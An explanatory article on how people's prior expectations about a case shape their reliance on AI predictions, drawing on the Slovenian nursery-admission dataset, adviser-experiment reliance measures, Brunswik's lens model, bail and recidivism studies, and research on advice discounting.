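# How people's prior expectations about a case shape their reliance on AI predictions

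## What is being judged before the model's prediction appears?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model produces a prediction about a case and a person makes the final decision. Researchers have studied it with loan applications, medical diagnoses, school admissions and forecasts of whether a defendant will reoffend. The person often sees the case as a table of facts about somebody's job, housing, family or health. Each fact is a cue, a piece of information that the person or the model can use. Many people who read such a table will have some idea of the answer before they see a prediction. This is their prior expectation, the outcome they think is likely or right for the case. Here, "outcome" means what actually happens in the case or what somebody decides about it, while "prediction" means only the model's output, given as a class, a score or a probability.

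When a model's prediction differs from what a person expected, either the model or the person may be wrong, and the person often can't quickly find out which. What people do then depends on exactly what they expected.

### A nursery-school application

A public dataset from Slovenia is one example. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Nursery* page (1997), nursery schools in Ljubljana had too many applicants for several years in the 1980s, and rejected applications often needed "an objective explanation". An expert system, a program that applies rules drawn up by specialists, ranked the applications using eight cues in three groups: the parents' employment and the child's current care, the family's structure and finances, and its social and health situation.

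The rows of the dataset are that system's verdicts, not records of real children. The documentation file, Rajkovic's *Nursery Database* (1997), lists 12,960 rows, one for each possible combination of cue values (3 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3). Frequencies in the data therefore can't be used to work out how many Ljubljana families got a place. The file lists five classes: not recommended (4,320 rows), recommended (2), very recommended (328), priority (4,266) and special priority (4,044). The repository's own table of variables shows only three class labels, probably by mistake, since they are identical to the values of the health cue. OpenML, a second public repository, has the same five classes and counts as the documentation file.

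Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, based an experiment on this dataset. They dropped the two rare classes and renamed the others Reject, Wait list and Priority accept. The dataset's English was an odd translation from Slovenian, with the most demanding jobs labelled "great_pret", so they worked with one of the dataset's creators to choose plainer names for the cue values. The table below uses their names where they exist and adds one possible application.

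| Cue | Possible values | Example family |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' employment | ordinary, somewhat difficult, challenging | challenging |
| Current childcare | good, sufficient, insufficient, critical, very critical | good |
| Family form | complete, completed, incomplete, foster | complete |
| Number of children | 1, 2, 3, more | 2 |
| Housing | adequate, somewhat inadequate, inadequate | adequate |
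| Finances | convenient, inconvenient | convenient |
| Social situation | unproblematic, somewhat problematic, problematic | unproblematic |
| Child's health | good, average, poor | average |

"Challenging" employment covers frequent relocation, long absences and jobs more than an hour away. "Good" childcare means a parent is out of work and able to look after the child. "Average" health means the child has a disorder relevant to admission, or illness in the family affects the child's development.

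Suppose the director of the nursery reads this table and expects the waiting list, because one parent is at home, the flat is fine, and other families are in worse trouble. The data give this expectation some support, since among all children with good current childcare, 54% of rows fall under Wait list and 11% under Priority accept. The model then predicts Priority accept. It is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a sequence of questions about the cues, and its prediction reflects a combination that the director overlooked. Children with good childcare almost always get priority when the parents' employment is challenging and the child's health is average. The director now has to make a final decision.

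Maruf and colleagues had 41 people go through most of this sequence. Participants imagined themselves as the director of a childcare centre that had bought an AI system, read a family's details, guessed the outcome and then saw the prediction. The guess matched the prediction in 138 of 205 judgements. That figure is not a good estimate of how often people and models agree in general, because the researchers chose applications in which some cue suggested a different outcome from the decision tree's prediction, showed participants the class probabilities before they guessed, and counted "can't decide" as disagreement. Participants also rated how willing they would be to act on the prediction, but did not make a final decision.

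### Three expectations about one case

The director's guess of "Wait list" is an expectation about the outcome. Two other expectations are easy to mistake for it.

One kind of expectation is about what this particular model will predict. A director who has used the tree for a month may have noticed that it checks health first, and that family form, number of children and finances never change its predictions. That director could think the family belongs on the waiting list and still correctly expect the tree to predict Priority accept. The prediction would then contradict the director's view of the case without being a surprise. Experiments do not always separate expectations about the model's prediction from expectations about the case itself. Maruf and colleagues asked participants for "an educated guess about the outcome", but describe what participants saw next as "the actual outcome"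 in one passage and as the tree's prediction in another. For a tree that is right on 93% of test cases, the difference is small in practice, but it grows as the model gets worse.

The other expectation is about how good the model is overall, so a person can hold it before seeing any case. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) measured it separately in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. Their participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person, and guessed which one was genuine. They then saw an AI's guess and could keep their own or switch. The researchers used stored guesses from the language model GPT-4 to create advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The 20% adviser left participants with fewer correct answers than they had started with, unless the researchers disclosed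 its accuracy. Using participants' stated beliefs about the AI, the researchers attributed the undue reliance to a gap between the adviser's expected and actual ability.

That disclosure changed what participants thought of the adviser, and their final answers changed too, even though it contained no information about who the genuine contestant was. Because the researchers fixed each adviser's accuracy, the result does not depend on how capable GPT-4 was. But people may well have come to expect more of AI since 2024, which would leave more room for disappointment.

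### Likely and deserved

People also call a prediction "reasonable" in two senses, meaning either that it is probably true or that it is fair and the family deserves it. In the example, the two senses differ a little. Priority accept is the likely outcome for this family because nearly all comparable rows have it, but a director may feel that a household with a parent at home should not go ahead of others.

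The split is much wider when the child's health is poor, the childcare very critical, the housing inadequate and the social situation problematic. The tree predicts Reject, because poor health leads to rejection whatever the other cues are. Maruf and colleagues note that it was the only reason anyone was rejected. A director who knows this will expect Reject and find the prediction reasonable in the first sense, but may find it unreasonable in the second, because the family with the greatest need gets nothing. On the other hand, the rejection may protect the child, since "poor" means that admission is not advisable given the child's health, and it requires the opinion of a professional service. This disagreement is about what nursery places are for, so more data on what the system decides will not settle it.

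The problem arises because the outcome in this dataset is itself a decision. Maruf and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on whether customers of a telephone company would leave or stay. That outcome is an event that doesn't depend on what anyone deserves, so an expectation about it can only be accurate or inaccurate. With school places, loans, benefits and bail, a person's first view often mixes a prediction of the decision with a judgement about what it should be. An experimenter who asks "what should the outcome be?" may not learn which one the answer expresses.

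### The adviser experiment

To measure how a prediction changes someone's first view, a researcher has to record that view before showing the prediction. Psychologists had a design for this long before it was applied to AI. One participant, the "judge", makes an estimate or answers a question, receives advice from an "adviser", and then gives a final answer. The difference between the two answers shows the influence of the advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe a wave of studies, beginning around 2020, that put an AI model in the adviser's place. The design is now close to standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 asked for a decision before showing the advice. Most also recruited lay participants, often through online crowd-work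 platforms, to judge cases outside their own line of work.

The design suits a table of facts and a single prediction, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that it fits a long chatbot conversation poorly, because the user's contribution and the chatbot's become hard to separate after a few turns.

### Measuring reliance

The adviser experiment measures reliance, which means acting on the prediction. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. A director with forty files left on a Friday may follow a model without trusting it much, while another may praise the model but overrule it every time.

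Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the model's correct predictions and overrides its wrong ones. Following a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. If the model's prediction of Priority accept is correct for the example family, the director who insists on the waiting list is under-relying on the model.

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the prediction. Say the director handles 100 applications, and the director's first view matches the model's prediction in 70 of them. The director keeps that view in all 70, and switches to the model's prediction in 12 of the other 30. The agreement fraction is then (70 + 12) / 100, or 0.82.

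The agreement fraction is a poor measure of influence, because 70 of the matches existed before the prediction appeared. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person ends with the model's answer, here 12 out of 30, or 0.4. A colleague who agreed with the model on 90 applications from the start and never changed an answer would have a higher agreement fraction (0.9) but a switch fraction of zero.

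Neither figure shows whether the switches were wise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) divides the disagreements into four kinds according to who was right. If the model was right in 20 of the director's 30 disagreements and the director in the other 10, the count might look like this:

| First view | Prediction | What the director does | Result | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | switches | correct reliance on the AI | 10 |
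| wrong | right | keeps first view | under-reliance | 10 |
| right | wrong | keeps first view | correct self-reliance | 8 |
| right | wrong | switches | over-reliance | 2 |

This director took good advice in 10 of 20 cases and resisted bad advice in 8 of 10. The table leaves out cases where the director and the model agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the prediction had any effect on them. Many older studies count these cases. If the director and the model both wrongly choose the waiting list, the traditional method records over-reliance, even if the director barely glanced at the prediction.

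For numerical answers the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the director puts the family's chance of a priority place at 30%, the model gives 80%, and the director settles on 40%. The weight is (40 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.2. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway toward it, and 1 means they adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. (The appendix in Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction upside down.) The weight captures changes that the switch fraction misses. At 40%, the director still thinks a priority place is unlikely, so a yes-or-no record would show no change.

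Whether under-reliance or over-reliance appears to be the bigger problem in an experiment can depend on the denominator. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials, overrode incorrect advice on 9.7%, and followed incorrect advice on the remaining 15.3%. Under-reliance was therefore the more common error across all trials. However, participants rejected about 28% of the correct advice they received and accepted about 61% of the incorrect advice, so over-reliance had the higher error rate. Their reliance was appropriate on roughly 64% of trials, and they would have reached 75% by following the AI every time.

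Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think the usual definition is flawed because it doesn't separate a person's belief about how often the AI is right from their judgement of the case at hand. A director who has no particular reason to doubt a model with 93% accuracy is sensible to follow it, yet the definition counts this as over-reliance whenever the model is wrong. Guo and colleagues propose comparing how often people side with the AI in disagreements with how often an ideally rational person with the same information would. They then split the loss in performance into two parts, one from siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other from doing so in the wrong cases. The 2026 experiment suggests that the second part is harder to change. Its four ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed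 the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

All of these definitions, including the one from Guo and colleagues, need a correct answer to score against. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that one exists for much of what people now ask AI about, such as relationships or careers. The nursery data contain an answer for every row, but those answers come from a set of rules from the 1980s. A director who admits the child with poor health because the family's need is greatest would be counted as under-relying on the model.

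## How do people turn a table of facts into an expected outcome?

The nursery director who expects "Wait list" can give reasons for it, such as the parent at home or the decent flat, but those reasons may not have produced the expectation. To find out which cues a person uses, psychologists collect many of that person's judgements and infer the cues from them. Much of this research uses the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed to study visual perception. Later researchers extended it to doctors, investors, weather forecasters and others who judge something they cannot observe directly.

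### The lens model

In a drawing of the model, the cues form a column in the middle, like a lens. Lines connect each cue to the outcome on the left and to the person's judgement on the right. The lines on the left show how strongly each cue is actually related to the outcome, and those on the right show how heavily the person relies on it. The more closely the person's reliance on the cues matches their actual relationship to the outcome, the more accurate the judgement.

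*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early application of the model by Kenneth Hammond in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' results on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

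The weights on the right-hand side can be recovered from the judgements alone. Suppose the director rates four applications for priority on a scale from 0 to 100, and the families differ only in employment and housing:

| Employment | Housing | Director's rating |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | adequate | 20 |
| challenging | adequate | 40 |
| ordinary | inadequate | 50 |
| challenging | inadequate | 70 |

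Inadequate housing adds 30 points whatever the employment, and challenging employment adds 20 whatever the housing. Those are the director's weights, even if the director has never thought in points. Real ratings are less tidy, because people often judge identical facts differently on different days. With more cases, a researcher fits a linear regression, which finds the weights that come closest to all the ratings at once:

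judgement = b₁ × cue₁ + b₂ × cue₂ + … + error

The weights become less certain when cues are correlated. If every badly housed family in the files is also short of money, no regression can separate the effects of housing and money. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing cases in which the cues vary independently, though some of the invented families will be rather unlikely.

A second regression uses the same cues but puts the real outcomes in place of the judgements, which shows how much each cue deserves to count. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, use the two regressions to break a person's accuracy into parts, with a formula known as the lens model equation:

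r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

| Term | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | achievement | correlation between the person's judgements and the outcomes |
| G | matching | correlation between the predictions of the two regressions; it is 1 if the person weights the cues in the right proportions |
| R_e | predictability | correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the regression on outcomes |
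| R_s | consistency | correlation between the judgements and the predictions of the regression on judgements |
| C | unmodelled agreement | correlation between the errors of the two regressions |

The equation comes from splitting both the outcome and the judgement into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. Regression leaves both remainders uncorrelated with the cues, so outcomes and judgements can correlate only through their predicted parts or through their remainders. With both variables scaled to a variance of 1, the predicted part of the outcome has a standard deviation of R_e and its remainder has one of √(1 − R_e²). For the judgement, these are R_s and √(1 − R_s²). One term of the equation is the correlation between the predicted parts multiplied by their standard deviations, and the other is the same product for the remainders.

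For a director with G = 0.9, R_e = 0.6, R_s = 0.8 and C = 0, achievement is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43. The director's weights are nearly right, and most of the shortfall comes from the task. Even perfect weights and perfect consistency would give only 0.6, because the cues don't predict the outcome any better than that. If the director applied the same weights with perfect consistency, achievement would be 0.54. A C of 0.2 would help almost as much, adding 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 for a total of about 0.53. C rises above zero when the person picks up predictive information that the regressions leave out, such as a fact missing from the researcher's list or a predictive combination of cues.

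Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 78 papers covering 259 task settings and almost 320,000 judgements. Mean achievement was 0.55, with matching at 0.81, consistency at 0.80 and predictability at 0.79. They estimated that replacing each person with a regression fitted to that person's own judgements would raise mean achievement to 0.64, because the regression applies the person's weights the same way every time. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 settings, so its averages may differ a little.

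The nursery's table has eight cues, and the researchers found that matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues but 0.71 in tasks with more than three. Experts achieved no more than novices, although they applied their own weights more consistently when the researchers adjusted for differences between the tasks.

### Adding, averaging and the single striking cue

A regression represents a person's judgment as a sum of points from each cue, so a favorable cue can offset an unfavorable one. People may be using a different process that yields similar answers.

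People may average the facts. Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), in *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, gave 18 San Diego judges eight invented robbery cases each and asked what bail they would set. The cases varied in the defendant's prior record and ties to the area, and in the amounts the prosecutor and the defence lawyer recommended. Each item had much the same effect whatever the others were, which fits both adding and averaging. But the judges' mean bail of $2,279 lay between the defence's mean recommendation ($550) and the prosecution's ($3,367), and an extra dollar in the prosecutor's figure raised bail by only about 22 cents. A judge who started from the prosecutor's figure and added money for a bad record would have set bail above it. Ebbesen and Konecni therefore preferred averaging, but didn't claim to have proved it.

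When people average the facts in a table, another piece of bad news can make a case look less urgent if it is milder than the rest. Suppose the director scores a family's need at 90 for housing and 80 for finances, then learns of a somewhat difficult social situation worth 60. Adding the scores raises the family's need from 170 to 230, but averaging them lowers it from 85 to about 77.

People may also let one cue decide. Karelaia and Hogarth call a set of weights non-compensatory if each weight is larger than all the smaller ones together, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. The lower cues then can't outweigh the top one, so a person can reach the same decision by looking at the cues in order and stopping early. In 2003, Dhami proposed a rule of this kind for bail decisions, the matching heuristic, which goes through a few cues and decides on the first worrying one. It described those decisions better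 than weighing the cues did. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* reports that this advantage did not replicate in traffic courts, though the heuristic fitted the decisions nearly as well as weighing while using only a fraction of the cues. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of how a judge reached a decision.

In the nursery data, poor health is a cue that the other cues can't offset, so a director who adds up a family's troubles will get cases of poor health badly wrong. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, people did worst on tasks with such non-compensatory weights (mean achievement 0.51) and best on tasks where all the cues deserved equal weight (0.66).

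People can also match the whole case to a type of person they remember. A director may read "unemployed, inadequate housing, problematic social situation", think of a particular family from three years ago, and expect this one to turn out the same way. Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, asked people which facts an algorithm should use, and one confident participant attributed their confidence to "Prior experience with individuals in some of the groups outlined." These types can mislead even when everybody shares them. According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, people naturally assume that a recently violent person will be violent again, but most do not reoffend.

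A regression on this director's judgements would spread the weight over employment, housing and social situation, as if each had counted separately. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that when people do not simply add cues together, it may be difficult or impossible to assess how important a single cue is. The weights from such a regression are best read as a summary of what somebody decides.

### What people think should count

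Another approach is to ask people directly. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people in the US about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of offending from a long questionnaire. Participants read that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide who could be released on bail. They saw a sample question for each of ten kinds of information and rated how fair it was to use the answer on a seven-point scale. The table shows ratings for seven of the ten from the 196 participants recruited on Amazon's crowd-work platform. The other participants, from a panel chosen to resemble the US population, ranked the items similarly but agreed with one another less.

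| Information | Sample question | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | type of offence charged | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | number of parole violations | 94% | 3% |
| Stability of employment and living situation | trouble paying bills | 62% | 29% |
| Neighbourhood safety | crime in the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | number of friends ever arrested | 26% | 67% |
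| Social life and free time | feeling left out | 23% | 70% |
| Education and school behaviour | grades in high school | 21% | 71% |

In a pilot survey, participants chose reasons for their ratings from a list of eight. They chose relevance in 74% of answers. More than 40% cited whether the information could be reliably assessed, and a similar share cited whether it causes the behaviour in question. In the main survey, participants rated each kind of information on all eight properties, so the researchers could estimate how each property was associated with the verdict when the others were held constant. Each additional point of relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47, which would raise the probability of that verdict from 50% to 71% for somebody who was evenly split. The odds rose much less with each point for causing the outcome (1.29), reliability (1.27) and being a matter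 of the defendant's own choice (1.18). They fell slightly with each point for privacy (0.95) and for the worry that using the information would trap people in a vicious cycle (0.84).

Participants who rated the properties alike mostly reached the same verdict, and a single statistical model predicted about 88% of the verdicts. Participants disagreed more about the properties, especially about what causes what. So two people who argue over whether unstable housing should count against a defendant may actually disagree about whether it makes people miss court dates. The survey can't rule out that people first dislike a question and then call it irrelevant, but a separate group that answered no fairness questions rated the properties almost the same way.

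The survey measured what people consider fair to use, which can differ from what they think predicts the outcome. Someone may believe that a defendant with many arrested friends is a high risk and still think it unfair to count those friends against the defendant.

**Employment** had majority support in the survey, but only as part of a joint item with living situation, so we can't tell how much of the 62% support was due to employment. Ebbesen and Konecni's invented cases also combined employment with other facts. A defendant with strong local ties had a job, had lived in San Diego for four to six years and had family there, while one with weak ties was unemployed, had arrived a month or two earlier and had family in northern California. The judges set bail roughly $1,100 higher for the defendant with weak ties, a larger effect than that of a prior record, but employment may have accounted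 for much of that difference or almost none of it.

Twice as many participants accepted the stability of a person's living situation as accepted the safety of the neighbourhood. Choice and relevance are plausible reasons for the difference, since a tenant has some control over paying the rent and almost none over nearby burglaries, but the survey did not test this pair of items separately.

Social situation had the least support of any factor except schooling. Yet in the San Diego cases, having relatives nearby counted in a defendant's favour. People may be comfortable counting family support in someone's favour but uncomfortable holding a person's family against them. Many tables, including the nursery's, use one word for both, such as "problematic".

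These views also depend on the decision. Van Berkel and colleagues asked 80 people whether an algorithm should use certain facts to predict reoffending or failure to repay a loan, and analysed the answers of 75. Participants accepted fewer facts for lending, even after the researchers allowed for the kind of fact. Age appeared in both scenarios, but nothing about employment did, and the researchers made up the borrowers' ages by rescaling their incomes. Participants were more willing to include loan size or the number of prior convictions after reading a text summary than after seeing a scatterplot, but less willing to include age.

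Research on such opinions is concentrated in the US and in criminal justice. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviews 39 studies, of which 23 took place in the US alone and eleven concerned criminal justice. A caseworker at a job centre in Poland might rank the same cues differently.

### What people say and what they decide

Ebbesen and Konecni also observed real bail hearings in San Diego and used the judges' decisions to estimate how much weight each fact carried. Local ties and prior record, which had mattered so much in the invented cases, had no effect on the bail set in these hearings. The prosecutor's recommendation almost entirely determined the amount. Prosecutors and defence lawyers based their recommendations mainly on the severity of the crime.

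Several things could explain the gap. Every invented case was a robbery, so severity could not influence those decisions and other cues could matter more. The real hearings were only observed, so ties could have affected the lawyers' recommendations, and through them the judges' decisions, without showing up in the judges' weights, although the finding about severity makes that less likely. Judges may also behave more like the textbook when a student hands them a neat list of facts. In court they had a recommendation from the start and may hardly have formed their own view.

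Ten years later, Ebbesen and Konecni (1985), in *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System*, concluded from evidence on bail, sentencing and plea bargaining that the policies decision makers actually follow differ from the ones they believe they follow. The actual policies were often simple and used only a few facts.

If this holds for nursery directors and loan officers, asking them what matters is a poor way to predict what they will expect in the next case. Most experiments with AI predictions give people a tidy table on a screen, so the cues people use there may not be the ones they would use at work.

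### The same fact can point in opposite directions

Poor housing counts against a loan applicant because it suggests that money is short and the loan may not be repaid. The same housing can move a child up the list at a nursery that gives places to the families who need them most. Unemployment counts against a defendant, a borrower and a family seeking a nursery place, but for different reasons. The defendant has weaker ties to the area, the borrower has less income, and the family has a parent who can look after the child.

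A fact that makes a good outcome less likely can also be a reason to give someone a resource. At a job centre, two years without work might lower a person's expected chance of finding a job soon but strengthen their claim to training. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, give a similar example from criminal justice, in which officials use risk scores to decide who gets limited resources such as community supervision. A reader who doesn't know what the score is for can therefore weight every cue in the table sensibly and still expect the wrong result.

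People seem to want each cue to always move the outcome in the same direction. In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) showed participants various explanations of an automated loan system. Participants asked, among other things, for explanations that matched their expectations and for disclosure of any relationship in which more of a cue always helps or always hurts. The health cue in the nursery data doesn't work this way, since a moderate problem can help secure a priority place but a serious one cannot. Someone who has seen a few moderate cases will probably expect the child with the worst health to get the highest priority.

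The direction in which a fact shifts the expected outcome also depends on what people infer from it. Many readers will take "six years at the same address" as a sign of a stable, dependable person, though it doesn't describe character. Ebbesen and Konecni report that defence lawyers in San Diego usually presented the accused as a responsible person by mentioning residence in the area, marriage and children, relatives nearby, and whether the accused had a job and for how long. COMPAS relies on a similar inference when it includes trouble paying bills under the heading of stable employment and living situation, since plenty of people with steady jobs have trouble paying bills.

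A trait that somebody infers only from the table adds no new information. It can only change how much the listed facts count, and it makes it easy to count one of them twice, for example first as a job and then as proof of reliability. A director who has met the family, however, may have information the model lacks, which would appear as a higher C in the lens equation. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, C averaged 0.13 when people had to find or infer the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when researchers gave them the values.

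### How accurate are these expectations?

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) asked 400 people recruited online to predict whether real defendants from Broward County would commit another crime within two years. Each participant read 50 short descriptions giving the defendant's sex, age, current charge and past offences. Participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS, a commercial prediction tool, was right 65% of the time. Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

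Lin and colleagues suspected that the set-up had flattered the participants. The descriptions contained only a handful of highly predictive facts, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and nearly half of the defendants did reoffend. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and 32,250 predictions, and varied all three conditions. They asked for probabilities and counted anything above 50% as a prediction of rearrest. These are the results for the Broward County defendants:

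| What participants predicted | Share of defendants rearrested | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any rearrest | 48% | 62% correct | 64% correct | 65% correct |
| rearrest for a violent crime | 11% | 60% correct | 83% correct | 89% correct |

The first row reproduces Dressel and Farid's result. In the second, people without feedback did far worse than the tool. A rule predicting that nobody will be rearrested would also be right 89% of the time, so the tool's score is less impressive than it looks, but the participants did far worse than that simple rule too. They made about 40 errors per 100 defendants. Only 11 in 100 were rearrested for a violent crime, so at least 29 of the 40 errors were false alarms.

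An outcome's base rate is the share of cases in which it occurs, and giving it too little weight is called base-rate neglect. To see how much the base rate should matter, suppose a combination of facts is twice as common among people who are rearrested as among people who are not. With a base rate of 48%, the odds of rearrest before reading the facts are 48 to 52. The facts double the odds to 96 to 52, a probability of 65%. With a base rate of 11%, the same facts turn odds of 11 to 89 into 22 to 89, a probability of 20%. A reader should expect a rearrest in the first situation but not in the second, even though the table of facts is the same.

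Lin and colleagues told their participants the base rate explicitly and repeatedly, but the participants still overestimated the risk wherever reoffending was less common. Seeing one outcome after another helped by gradually making them less likely to predict a rearrest.

Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcomes improved their judgement, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two findings rest on different measures. Achievement in the lens model is a correlation, so it doesn't change if a person lowers every estimate by the same amount. Lowering every estimate is the correction that someone who overpredicts crime needs, and it can turn many wrong answers into right ones. Learning which defendants are riskier is harder. In the lens studies, people improved most when researchers told them how the cues relate to the outcome.

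Extra facts improved how well the statistical models ranked offenders by risk, but did not do the same for people. For two other groups of offenders, Lin and colleagues gave some participants a sentence on each of ten further topics, including employment, education and drug use. The participants became hardly any more accurate. In one of these groups, people on probation, the half whom participants judged riskiest contained 58% of those who later went back to prison, when picking at random would give 50%. The half that an established checklist rated riskiest contained 74%, and a regression using the same facts as the participants reached 80%. The facts were useful for prediction, but people reading them one defendant at a time mostly failed to use them well. The experiment does not show how much of the useful information came from employment.

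Participants in these studies were not judges, and they were paid a few dollars to assess 50 strangers. But professionals may get less feedback to learn from. Lin and colleagues point out that judges may never find out what happened to the people they sentenced or released on bail. The nursery director sees how the admitted children get on but hears little about the others.

An AI model can correct a mistaken sense of the base rate or make it worse. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people in the UK diagnosed patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue fever from ten nonspecific symptoms. They had read that colds are the most common human disease and that dengue is very rare in Europe. Before seeing the AI's prediction, they chose influenza about as often as a cold, which the researchers count as base-rate neglect. They chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a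 cold, which the researchers count as little neglect. That standard is lenient, because Europe had only six locally acquired cases of dengue. But the researchers did not select patients to match how common each disease is in real life, so participants who stuck to the true base rates would have missed many of the dengue cases.

Each participant used two models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. With the balanced model, participants chose dengue and influenza less and less often as the trials went on. With the dengue-heavy model, they gradually chose dengue more often, even in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the prediction for that patient. The researchers added this analysis of changes over time after registering their plans, and the sample was small. If the result holds, an expectation recorded before the prediction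 appears is independent of the model only in the first few cases, because after that the person has begun to learn what the model usually predicts.

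## How far does one prediction move someone who already has a view?

People who already have an estimate usually move only part of the way toward advice, even when the adviser knows as much as they do. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting. *Social information use and social information waste* (2021) counts 45 studies in which people underused what others knew or did, and four in which they overused it.

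In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 students guessed the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each guess beside another student's and gave a final answer, with a bonus for accuracy. On average, they moved only about a quarter of the way toward the other student's guess (a mean weight of advice of 0.27). The other students' guesses were about as accurate as their own (off by 50 years on average, against 56), so moving halfway would have been reasonable. Using the correct dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44.

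Few of the students moved 27% of the way. The weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of answers, 0.7 or more in 22%, and in between in only 20%. An average can therefore misrepresent what individuals do. For example, five nursery directors might each put a family's chance of a priority place at 30% and then see a model's prediction of 80%. If four ignore the model and the fifth adopts its figure, their average rises to 40%.

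These students lost little accuracy by discounting the advice. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw it, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced the error by only another 3–6%, which was not statistically significant. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants missed an average of 13% of the accuracy they could have gained. People lose more accuracy by discounting advice when the adviser is much better than they are, as an AI model may be.

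### Advice that is far from the first estimate

In a second experiment, Yaniv chose advice that was near each student's own guess, further away or very far from it. The average distances were 24, 50 and 94 years. These were the mean weights for students whose first guesses were more or less accurate than the median:

| Student's knowledge | Near advice | Intermediate | Far advice |
|---|---|---|---|
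| High | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Low | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The better-informed students gave distant advice the least weight, while the others showed no clear pattern. When Yaniv created the advice by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years, both groups gave less weight to more distant advice. Distant advice still moved people's estimates further. A weight of 0.17 on a gap of 94 years is a shift of about 16 years, compared with about 8 years for the near advice.

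*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) later corrected this picture with six experiments, in which people gave less weight to advice when it was very far from their estimate and also when it was very close. Someone who estimates 30% and then reads a prediction of 33% may keep their estimate and simply feel more confident in it. The weight of advice does not measure that added confidence, so a low weight on close advice doesn't have to mean distrust.

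### Why people favour their own estimate

One explanation for why people discount advice is anchoring, in which they start from their own estimate and adjust it too little. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* cites two findings against this. People still discount advice when they receive it before seeing the task, and so have no estimate of their own to start from. They also often keep their estimate unchanged or adopt the advice completely, whereas anchoring would lead them to adjust partway.

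Yaniv prefers the explanation that people know why they chose their own answer but usually don't know why the adviser chose a different one, so their own answer seems better supported. This would explain why better-informed students discounted advice more, since they could remember more evidence for their guess. It also fits a result from the third experiment, where students gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth than to advice that pointed away from it, without being told which was which.

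People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own view, but they also discount it in unfamiliar situations, where they have few such reasons. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* separates a rational version of this explanation from a biased one. In the rational version, people give their own estimate extra weight because they remember the facts behind it, so hiding those facts should make them more open to advice. Soll and Mannes hid the facts and found no such change. Their result does not rule out the biased version, in which people look for new reasons to support what they already think.

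A third possibility is overconfidence. Yaniv's students generally overrated their knowledge, although those who knew less did take more advice. But participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* discounted advice even when researchers told them their own accuracy and the adviser's, so a mistaken belief about who is better overall can't be the whole explanation.

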